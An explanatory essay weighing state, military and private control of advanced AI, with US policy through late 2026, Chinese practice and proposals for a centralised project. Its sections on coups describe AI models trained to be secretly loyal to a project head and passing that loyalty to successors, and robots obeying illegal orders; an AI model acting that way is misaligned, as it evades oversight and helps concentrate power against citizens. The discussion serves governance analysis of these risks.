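# State, military or private control of advanced AI: which is safer, and how military rivalry affects the answer

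## What does it mean for a state, a military or a company to control AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build them. The government buys access, and in 2026 it set up a voluntary review of some models before release. People in AI governance disagree about whether this arrangement is safe. Some think the state, perhaps through its armed forces, should control a technology this powerful. Others expect a government, and especially a military, to be a more dangerous developer than a company. Rivalry between states complicates both positions, because a government that sees a rival building AI for war may feel unable to slow down, regardless of who runs the labs in its own country.

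Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that states were far more involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications than they are in AI. State control of AI means that a government directs how developers build it, by owning the developer, running its own project or compelling firms. Military control is state control exercised by the armed forces or a defence ministry. Several forms of control lie between a free market and an army laboratory, and much of the argument is about those.

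### The forms of control, from least state involvement to most

At the low end, companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The United States came close to this in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The order, which President Biden issued in 2023, had required developers of very large models to report their training plans and the results of certain safety tests to the government. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, though it never required companies to run any particular test.

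Under regulation, a company still owns and builds the model, but the government sets conditions. Licensing is the strict version, in which a company cannot release a model without permission. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one example, the American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026. Before first releasing a model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, access to it and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Because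 the NSA is part of the defence establishment, the military can have a role even under regulation.

Militaries can also buy access to private models that firms have built mainly for other customers. This gives them some say over how the models are used but much less over how they are trained, and the military and the firms come to depend on each other. In the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group argues that national security increasingly depends on the innovation, ethical standards and business decisions of a few technology firms.

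A state can also become a part owner, and what it gains depends on the terms. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes two such deals. The US government agreed to invest up to $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about a tenth of the company. A minority stake like this brings a share in the company's value but, by itself, little say over what the company builds. At US Steel, the government holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. A veto can give a state considerable influence even if it invests very little money.

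A government can go further and compel a company without owning any of its shares. In the United States, the law usually proposed for this is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Hastings-Woodhouse reads it as letting the executive make private companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and letting the President control how the market distributes the materials, services and facilities needed for that effort. The first power would let the government make an AI developer work for it. The second could let it direct so much computing capacity to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would amount to a ban without an explicit law. The result would resemble nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the Act's literal wording seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially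 without approval from Congress or the courts.

The last two forms are both centralised projects, meaning one government-directed effort that replaces or absorbs a country's competing frontier developers. Civilian officials might run it, perhaps under a board of technical experts that Congress has empowered to block new training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends such a board. Alternatively, the armed forces might run it within a chain of command, with military advantage as the goal. Proposals do not always specify whether control would be civilian or military. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" (the US Army ran the original) to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task.

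### Developers and users

The organisation that develops an AI model may not be the one that uses it. The developer trains the model, shapes its behaviour and tests it, while the user decides what to do with it. An army can rely heavily on a model it had no say in developing, and a company can build a model without knowing what an intelligence agency does with it.

The line is blurred, though, because a developer that can update or switch off its model keeps some power over the user. Trump set out to remove that power in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers may still train their next models as they like. The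 rule makes AI systems more reliable for commanders, but it also weakens a check on the government that some people count on companies to provide. Anthropic and the Pentagon had already fallen out over limits of this sort.

### Four kinds of safety

People who call one form of control "safer" than another often have different dangers in mind. There are at least four.

- Freedom from accidents and loss of control. An AI system may fail, or act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Much here depends on alignment, the degree to which a system does what its developers and users intend.
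- Protection against theft and misuse. A spy may copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that suffice to run the model elsewhere. A customer may use it to attack a power grid or design a pathogen.
- Avoidance of war. AI in weapons and planning may make a crisis escalate, and the attempt to get ahead in AI may itself provoke an attack.
- Protection against abuse of power. Whoever holds the system, whether a president, a general or a chief executive, may use it against citizens or rivals.

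A centralised government project could protect AI model weights better and still make war more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that companies may be unable, without government help, to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. Moving the work into one guarded government facility would plausibly make theft harder. But it would also show every rival that the country is making a national bid for decisive advantage, and give them a single target. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore advises the leaders of any such project to plan from the start for sabotage and threats of military action as it nears its goal, and for a power grab from inside. Two people might agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the project is safer, because one worries more about theft and the other about war.

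### The United States in December 2026

American firms build frontier AI and the American military buys it. This remained true through 2026, but in the second half of the year the federal government became more closely involved with the companies in several ways.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to help decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and under one clause nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

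Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a stricter but nearly identical order on 21 May, with a 90-day window. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned to argue that such a delay would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

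The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that voluntary review could catch vulnerabilities earlier. It could also leave gaps if big developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the time is too short to find the risks. Gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could create a new target for attackers. The paper also notes that federal attention has moved from alignment, a concern of the Biden order, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. Of the four kinds of safety, the order therefore mostly addresses theft and misuse, and does little about loss of control. The administration did not always rely on voluntary cooperation. According to the paper, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

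The White House followed with a military memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June, months after the Pentagon released its own AI strategy in January. Besides the rule against switching systems off, the memorandum gave the Department of Defense (which it calls the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise procurement so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. It gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy, though waivers of up to a year are possible. Government use of AI must respect civil liberties, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring this. Agencies may develop AI themselves where commercial products are inadequate, but buying is plainly the default. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring,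 in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expect the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

The details of the pre-release review are harder to establish because the administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a partisan account that relays anonymous sourcing from Axios, the review covers only closed models and exempts open-source ones. The text was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026) listed several unknowns in *The Many Open Questions About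 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot check whether "de facto licensing" is a fair description, because a voluntary review differs from a licence in what happens to a company that refuses.

State ownership of AI developers remained mostly talk. In June Trump said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies, and Buntz cites reports that officials had held preliminary discussions about buying shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. In July Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% stake for US sovereign funds.

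The US government already holds such stakes elsewhere in the economy. Around the start of December, CBS News put the number of companies at 41, citing an analysis by the Cato Institute, a think tank. Its examples are in steel, chips and minerals. It also cited a report that Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers need. Trump had said in November that he would have "loved" one but worried about the legal issues. Tad DeHaven of Cato objects that the government is supposed to be a referee and now has a personal interest in some of the teams. This objection has some force for AI safety, because a government that profits when a company's shares rise has a reason to go easy on that company's next model. The critic Gary Marcus, whom Buntz quotes, argues that foreigners will not trust an AI company that Washington partly owns.

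On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. The name comes from an order of the same day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) cautions that voluntary commitments like these can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for firms that never signed.

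Of all the federal measures, this one comes closest to addressing loss of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. By then they are also to announce how they will monitor alignment, so that models do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance by that date. These deadlines are for setting up the controls, and it will take longer to learn whether they work.

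A task force that Trump named the Super Intelligence Force oversees federal AI policy. He announced it on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its stated job is to coordinate the effort to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. The force does not run the companies, so this is not military control, but putting an intelligence chief in charge and including a Pentagon official suggests that security concerns will be considered first.

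### China: private firms within reach of the state

China also has private AI developers, but they differ in what the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs, can ask of them. The Belfer Center's study group describes a system in which the leadership sets the direction, companies do much of the development, and military-civil fusion, the policy of joining the civilian technology sector to the armed forces, is meant to bring the results to the military. A 2017 national plan laid out how AI should serve the economy, society and national security. In 2020 the leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, as part of modernising the People's Liberation Army by 2035.

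Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security organs on request. Since 2022 companies have also had to register with the central government any algorithm that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. This registry protects the state from its public more than it protects anyone from a malfunctioning model. Of the forms of control described above, China combines private development with regulation and standing compulsion. An American firm can turn down a Pentagon contract and risk losing business, whereas a Chinese firm cannot lawfully refuse a request from the security organs.

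It is less certain how tightly the system works in practice. The Belfer group says only that fusion "could plausibly" help frontier research reach the military efficiently. Its most concrete example is a team at Xi'an Technological University that used a model from DeepSeek, a private Chinese firm, to generate military simulations. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the researchers could have done this without a state order or the company's help.

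## Why might state or military control be safer?

People who want the state to take charge of frontier AI have different reasons. Some think companies have too little to lose from a disaster. Others worry about competition between companies, foreign spies, or executives making decisions that belong to voters. Still others think armed forces are better than start-ups at handling dangerous things. The arguments don't depend on each other, and they support different kinds of state control.

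Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI laboratory, made the fullest case for state control in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays about superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than people) published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the army was unlikely to employ the researchers directly. Instead, he expected the leading laboratories and cloud companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power.

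Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a prediction that a government AI project will happen, whether or not it is good. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts up to 21 May 2026, found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project, though some of his deadlines had yet to pass. But he also argues that a government project would be the only sane option, and that argument doesn't depend on his dates.

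### Companies would not pay for most of a catastrophe

A company deciding how much to spend on safety weighs that spending against what an accident would cost the company. If most of the harm would fall on other people, it will spend less than is best for society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

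The problem is worse for very large accidents, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on removing the risk. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about frontier AI, reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. A state, by contrast, should count all the harm to its citizens.

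There is less evidence from AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. It also said that direct studies of the AI market were lacking.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the harm rather than the provider. Both can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. An agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the effective number of safety-training examples, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained language model, *b* is the size of the safety penalty and *β* is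 how easily the language model learns. Each extra example therefore reduces the cost by less than the one before.

Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since an agency that lowers its costs gains at its rivals' expense. The provider, which trains the AI model, may spend too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't settle whether state control is safer. But it suggests that any underspending on safety is likely to be by the provider, which a state project would replace.

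In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that AI is a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a handful of untrustworthy "oligarchs", with the public's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives at stake. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and who still works there. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He unfairly treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people, when a threshold for blocking a release does not authorise harm below it. His better point is that outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the builders' warnings are sincere or a way to inflate share prices. Nationalisation would not necessarily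 fix that, since, as Aschenbrenner notes, neither Congress nor even the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project.

Even if companies do underinvest, the government has cheaper remedies than taking them over. It could require them to buy insurance, so that they pay for the risk in regular premiums before any accident. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it will never have to cover. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes a penalty for deploying AGI without independent safety certification, which would apply before any disaster. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards also raise investment, though strict ones reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

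States wouldn't suffer all the harm from a global catastrophe either, since many of the victims would be foreigners. The 2026 safety report warns that countries may also face a trade-off between safety and progress, particularly if they think other countries are not taking similar precautions.

### A single project would have no domestic competitor

The second argument is that a merged project would have more time to investigate safety problems. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival in capability and a year ahead of the best Chinese laboratory. If it stops for three months to investigate a worrying test result, the American rival overtakes it. A merged project could "spend some of our lead", in Aschenbrenner's phrase, by stopping for the same three months, and still be nine months ahead of China.

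Aschenbrenner thinks this would matter most during what he calls an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress once AI systems do AI research themselves. Someone might have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay the next training run while intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model. He compares the task to fighting a war and doubts that regulators could keep up with a situation that changed every week.

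Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could also set one standard for when to halt development, without the risk that the developer with the weakest safeguards would pull ahead. She points out that in 2024, Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

The size of this advantage depends on what would happen without a merger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, argues that regulation could also temper racing between American companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, since it gives companies reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research in order to look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Teams inside a single project could still race each other.

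The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might get further ahead and gain more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but says it is very uncertain.

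I find the argument convincing about American companies and much weaker about the race with China.

 

### Guarding model weights

Aschenbrenner expects China's intelligence service to make stealing model weights its top priority, and he thinks a private company probably can't defend itself against that. The RAND finding that Hastings-Woodhouse cites supports this view. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a facility secured for classified information), limits on leaving the job, and physical protection of the data centres. He also regards theft as a safety problem, because once another state has the weights, safety depends on that state's caution as well as America's.

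Aschenbrenner says that security alone makes a government project necessary, but his evidence shows only that companies need the government's help. The government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to meet a high standard. Aschenbrenner also compares AI with bombers and submarines. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that the state keeps their designs secret even though much of the supply chain is private and open, so it might protect military uses of AI without taking over the industry.

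A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. However, Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. A large enough project might even give spies more people and buildings to target than the separate companies would have. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the means and the strongest motive to steal them. That would still help against terrorists or small hostile states, but Aschenbrenner mainly wants to keep the weights from China.

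### Public authority and the private veto

Some decisions about AI may be too important for a company to make, however competent it is. Aschenbrenner compares private control of superintelligence to giving a chief executive command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, laws and the expectation that generals will refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for a long time, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

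*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a public question session that Altman held at the end of February 2026, just after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Altman said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though this didn't seem very likely. He was surprised that critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer, at least in theory, to Congress and voters. He said he would be terrified by a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government, and also by one in which the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Altman was defending an unpopular contract at the time, and his remarks were about who should decide, not whether a government would build AGI more safely.

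Robert Dees, a retired US Army major general, objects in *A retired general's warning* (2026) that the Pentagon buys access to AI while private firms control its training, testing and development. He argues that this gives a few unaccountable companies an "effective veto power" over national defence. He thinks elected officials and military leaders should settle questions about autonomous weapons, targeting and surveillance, rather than companies through their terms of use. He was writing after Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on such terms.

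Dees wants open-source models that the United States and its allies can audit, modify and run without a supplier's permission, but he does not propose to nationalise the AI companies. Government teams, research institutions or partnerships with industry could build the models. Marks (2026), another retired major general, likewise wants AI infrastructure that the country can "inspect, adapt, and control", and favours open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

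This conflicts with the argument about theft. Aschenbrenner rejects releasing model weights openly because it would give China free access to American superintelligence. A government could keep a model's weights to itself and still inspect and modify them, but it would need its own developer or a supplier willing to hand over the weights.

Dees's proposal also might not add much safety. Auditing a model could help the armed forces find faults, and a supplier could no longer cut them off in the middle of an operation. But Dees also complains that outside approval slows the military down. Removing a company's veto would end that delay but also remove a check on the military, so whether it improves safety depends on how carefully the military makes decisions. The June 2026 memorandum already restricts suppliers' power to disable systems, without any change of ownership.

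Futurism reported in March 2026 that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, has warned that the technology industry will cause its own nationalisation if it destroys jobs and refuses to help the military. He may be right, but a prediction that the state will not let companies refuse is not evidence that the state would use the technology more safely.

### Experience with dangerous technology

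Armed forces already have people with security clearances, clear lines of responsibility and long experience with weapons that can kill many people. The US Navy's record with nuclear reactors is the usual example. Governments also have procedures for urgent warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. She suggests adapting it for reports of dangerous AI capabilities.

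This experience might not transfer to AI. Engineers can state how often a reactor design may suffer a core meltdown and check the design against that limit. No comparable method exists for a highly capable AI model, and most people who know how to test one work outside the armed forces. People in a chain of command also have to report bad news upwards, which is difficult when it means contradicting a superior. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to speak up, because failures to do so often cause crashes.

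Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent. He notes that before the Manhattan Project got going, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research and for months ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. He hopes a state would at least treat the job with the seriousness it needs.

### Civilian or military control

Most of these arguments don't favour the armed forces over a civilian agency. A civilian agency has as much reason as a defence ministry to consider harm to the public, and a civilian project would also end racing between American companies. The argument from public authority supports control by elected officials under the law. The objection to companies having a veto supports military control over how soldiers use AI, which is different from control over how developers build it.

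Security is a closer case, because military and intelligence agencies have much of the expertise, but they could guard a laboratory without running it. The Department of Energy, a civilian department, is responsible for America's nuclear weapons facilities. Only the argument from experience directly favours the armed forces, and its relevance to AI is the most doubtful.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians in charge of safety decisions even though AGI would have great military value. Her precedent is the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the President on nuclear energy. Some Manhattan Project leaders had recognised that nuclear energy would have broad civilian uses and should not be under military control. But the committee's four scientific advisers were not full members, and their recommendations were not binding. She would give technical experts full membership and a binding vote.

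### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that a government should adopt to make a centralised AGI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

1. Reporting. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Staff could also file a formal dissent through a representative who kept their name secret, and the project would have to resolve it.
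2. Pauses. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. The official who carried out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could order a halt too.
3. A board with legal power. Besides ruling on large training runs, the expert board could block certain internal uses of a model. Irreversible decisions would need a supermajority. Before each major stage the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead was acceptably safe.
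4. Audit and risk monitoring. An internal audit team would check that staff followed the rules and look for ways the alignment methods could fail. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. It would have no part in deciding which risks were worth taking, since that could bias its estimates.
5. Geopolitical planning. A separate office would track rivals' progress and write the project's crisis plans. Keeping it apart from the developers matters because they could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious.
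6. Verification. A national laboratory would develop ways for each party to an international agreement to check that the others were keeping it, including controls built into AI chips. This work would need less secrecy than the main project, so other countries could help.
7. Limits on automated research. The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over AI research and how far they could speed it up. If they made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

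A company could adopt many of these features, such as reporting, safety cases and staff authority to stop a training run, and a regulator could require them. State control adds things that a company can't provide, such as a nationwide halting threshold, access to classified intelligence and the authority to negotiate with China. A state project without the seven features would have those powers but little to ensure that it used them cautiously. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a project that isn't careful enough could do more damage to national security than leaving development to companies.

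Her own rules would also be hard for such a project to follow. She thinks that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than those of 2025, so a project that required one would probably have to pause. She would then have the United States tell China, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty. Forethought notes that a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find stopping politically harder, even with a larger lead.

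## Why might private control be safer?

The main argument for private control is that a government can stop a careless or malicious company, but hardly anyone can stop a government that has the most powerful AI to itself. The argument doesn't depend on companies being more careful than governments. Supporters also worry that a state project would work in secret and alarm rival states.

### A government can punish a company more easily than itself

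If a company releases a dangerous model, the government can fine the company or block the product, and anyone harmed can sue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the US government could also halt work on more advanced models until a company met safety standards. When the government is the developer, the officials who would order a halt and those who would have to carry it out answer to the same president. Courts and Congress could still intervene, but only if they knew what was happening, and almost nobody in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project.

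A company can also take the government to court, which a laboratory inside the Pentagon could not do. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* describes how a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in 2026 after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain threat.

Adam Thierer makes a broader argument against state ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes partial government stakes as well as outright nationalisation, and sees four dangers:

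- Officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, so fewer people could try new ideas.
- Companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians.
- The United States would lose the private investment and competition that put it ahead of other countries.
- Officials could use their influence over AI models to control what people read and say.

Political interference in state-owned enterprises leads to unclear responsibility and a lack of accountability, according to OECD reports cited by Thierer. He also notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Both points support the view that governments supervise their own businesses badly.

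Thierer's other evidence gives less support to private control. The economist Alfred Kahn concluded in the 1970s that the Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines at their customers' expense, and that abolishing it was the only effective remedy. But the airlines were private companies, and if regulators tend to side with the industries they regulate, the government may not discipline AI companies well either. Thierer's example of censorship, a federal official threatening broadcasters' licences, also involves private firms. His essay is much stronger on innovation and free speech than on accidents, because it says almost nothing about loss of control.

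### Several developers can check one another

If an army buys all its AI from one project, a single hidden flaw could affect every system it uses. With several suppliers, one company's AI could monitor another's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this monitoring matters because only a developer with similar technology may be able to find a well-hidden flaw. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it could audit its models properly, and its own audits might rely on AI systems with the same flaw.

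Competition may also produce more ideas. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that breakthroughs come from many people exploring separately. He uses the Soviet Union as a warning about centralisation, even though it put the first satellite and the first person into space. His argument is about productivity, but it could also apply to alignment, since nobody yet knows which methods will work on much more capable models. Frey wants governments to protect competition rather than the companies that currently lead.

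However, having more developers means more chances of a disaster. Suppose four companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model in a way that harms the whole world. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. On these numbers, a single project would be safer as long as its risk was below 3.9%. The companies can lower the risk by checking one another, but only if they find the fault before the accident.

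### How AI could help a small group seize power

Governments already control armies, police forces and prisons. Davidson and colleagues explain why AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategy and hacking could make this power much easier to abuse.

Even dictators currently need other people's cooperation. A general can't stage a coup if soldiers refuse to take part, and a president who wants to break the law needs officials to carry out the orders. AI could remove this restraint by replacing the soldiers and officials with systems that obey one person.

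This could happen without anyone planning a coup. During a crisis, an army might hurry to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but doesn't specify which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots might then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

The head of an AI project might also have AI systems make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass on the loyalty, until the armed forces were using systems that would obey him in a coup. This would have been very difficult in 2025, because it would have required a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. It would become easier if AI systems took over most AI research and few people were still checking the code.

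Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of it, all helping the same few people with strategy, propaganda or new weapons.

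A small lead could also become a large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years did. A project four months ahead of its rivals would then have a huge advantage.

Controlling only part of the armed forces might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. The new rulers could then use AI to replace striking workers and even their own supporters.

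A single national project makes all this more likely. No comparable developer could check its models for secret loyalties, it would have no commercial reason to share the best ones, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. With a private developer, a president who wanted to use AI in a coup might need the company's help, and a chief executive who wanted to do the same would first have to get the company's systems into the army. Bostrom calls a similar arrangement a "dual veto", because the company and the government would each have significant power. The White House's June 2026 memorandum weakened the company's veto by restricting suppliers' ability to disable military systems.

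Davidson and colleagues don't claim to know how many leaders would attempt a coup. They think leaders of AI projects, including company chief executives, are the most likely to create secret loyalties. The coup argument therefore supports keeping any single group from controlling the most capable AI more strongly than it supports private development. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If a government must centralise development, they would prefer a public-private partnership overseen by legislators and courts, and ideally by allied countries.

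### Forethought's comparison of one project with several

The research organisation Forethought weighs this danger against the benefits of merging Western AGI developers. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote this comparison, so the concern about power in it isn't independent support for the coup argument.

| What would change | Likely effect of a merger | Main uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less racing, though perhaps not much less | Whether regulation could restrain separate companies; whether they would also compete on safety |
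| Racing with China | Unclear | How much pooled computing power would speed up the United States; how strongly China would respond |
| Concentration of power | More concentration | How well markets and legal checks would work inside one project; how concentrated power would become anyway |
| Security of model weights | Unclear | How large the project would be; whether it would attract worse attacks; how well the government could protect several companies |

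A single project would concentrate power more than competing companies would, partly because it could keep its best models to itself. Competing companies want to sell their best products to as many customers as possible. A single project would also be closer to the government. Forethought notes that there is only one president, and he can't be as involved with several companies as with one project.

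A government could design a project to reduce these risks, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models and by banning the project from lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a government can change its policy, while companies in a competitive market have to keep selling to survive.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but it gives several reasons why this could be wrong. It may be impossible to secure several projects well enough, or China may lack the computing power to speed up in response. The answer also depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought puts the chance below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept everything in the table and still favour a merger, if it gave developers more time to work on safety.

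Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It also points out that both depend on the US government doing its job well. A government that regulates companies badly would probably run its own project badly too.

### Secrecy and outside criticism

Anyone with access to a commercial model can test it and publish what they find. Outsiders couldn't do this with a classified model, and even the researchers working on it might not be able to discuss its failures with colleagues elsewhere. Bostrom therefore expects more transparency from a company than from a project run by the security services. Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish their models' specifications, which describe how the models should behave, with redactions for military uses. They also want academics and journalists to receive safety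 information where possible, so that more people can notice a problem.

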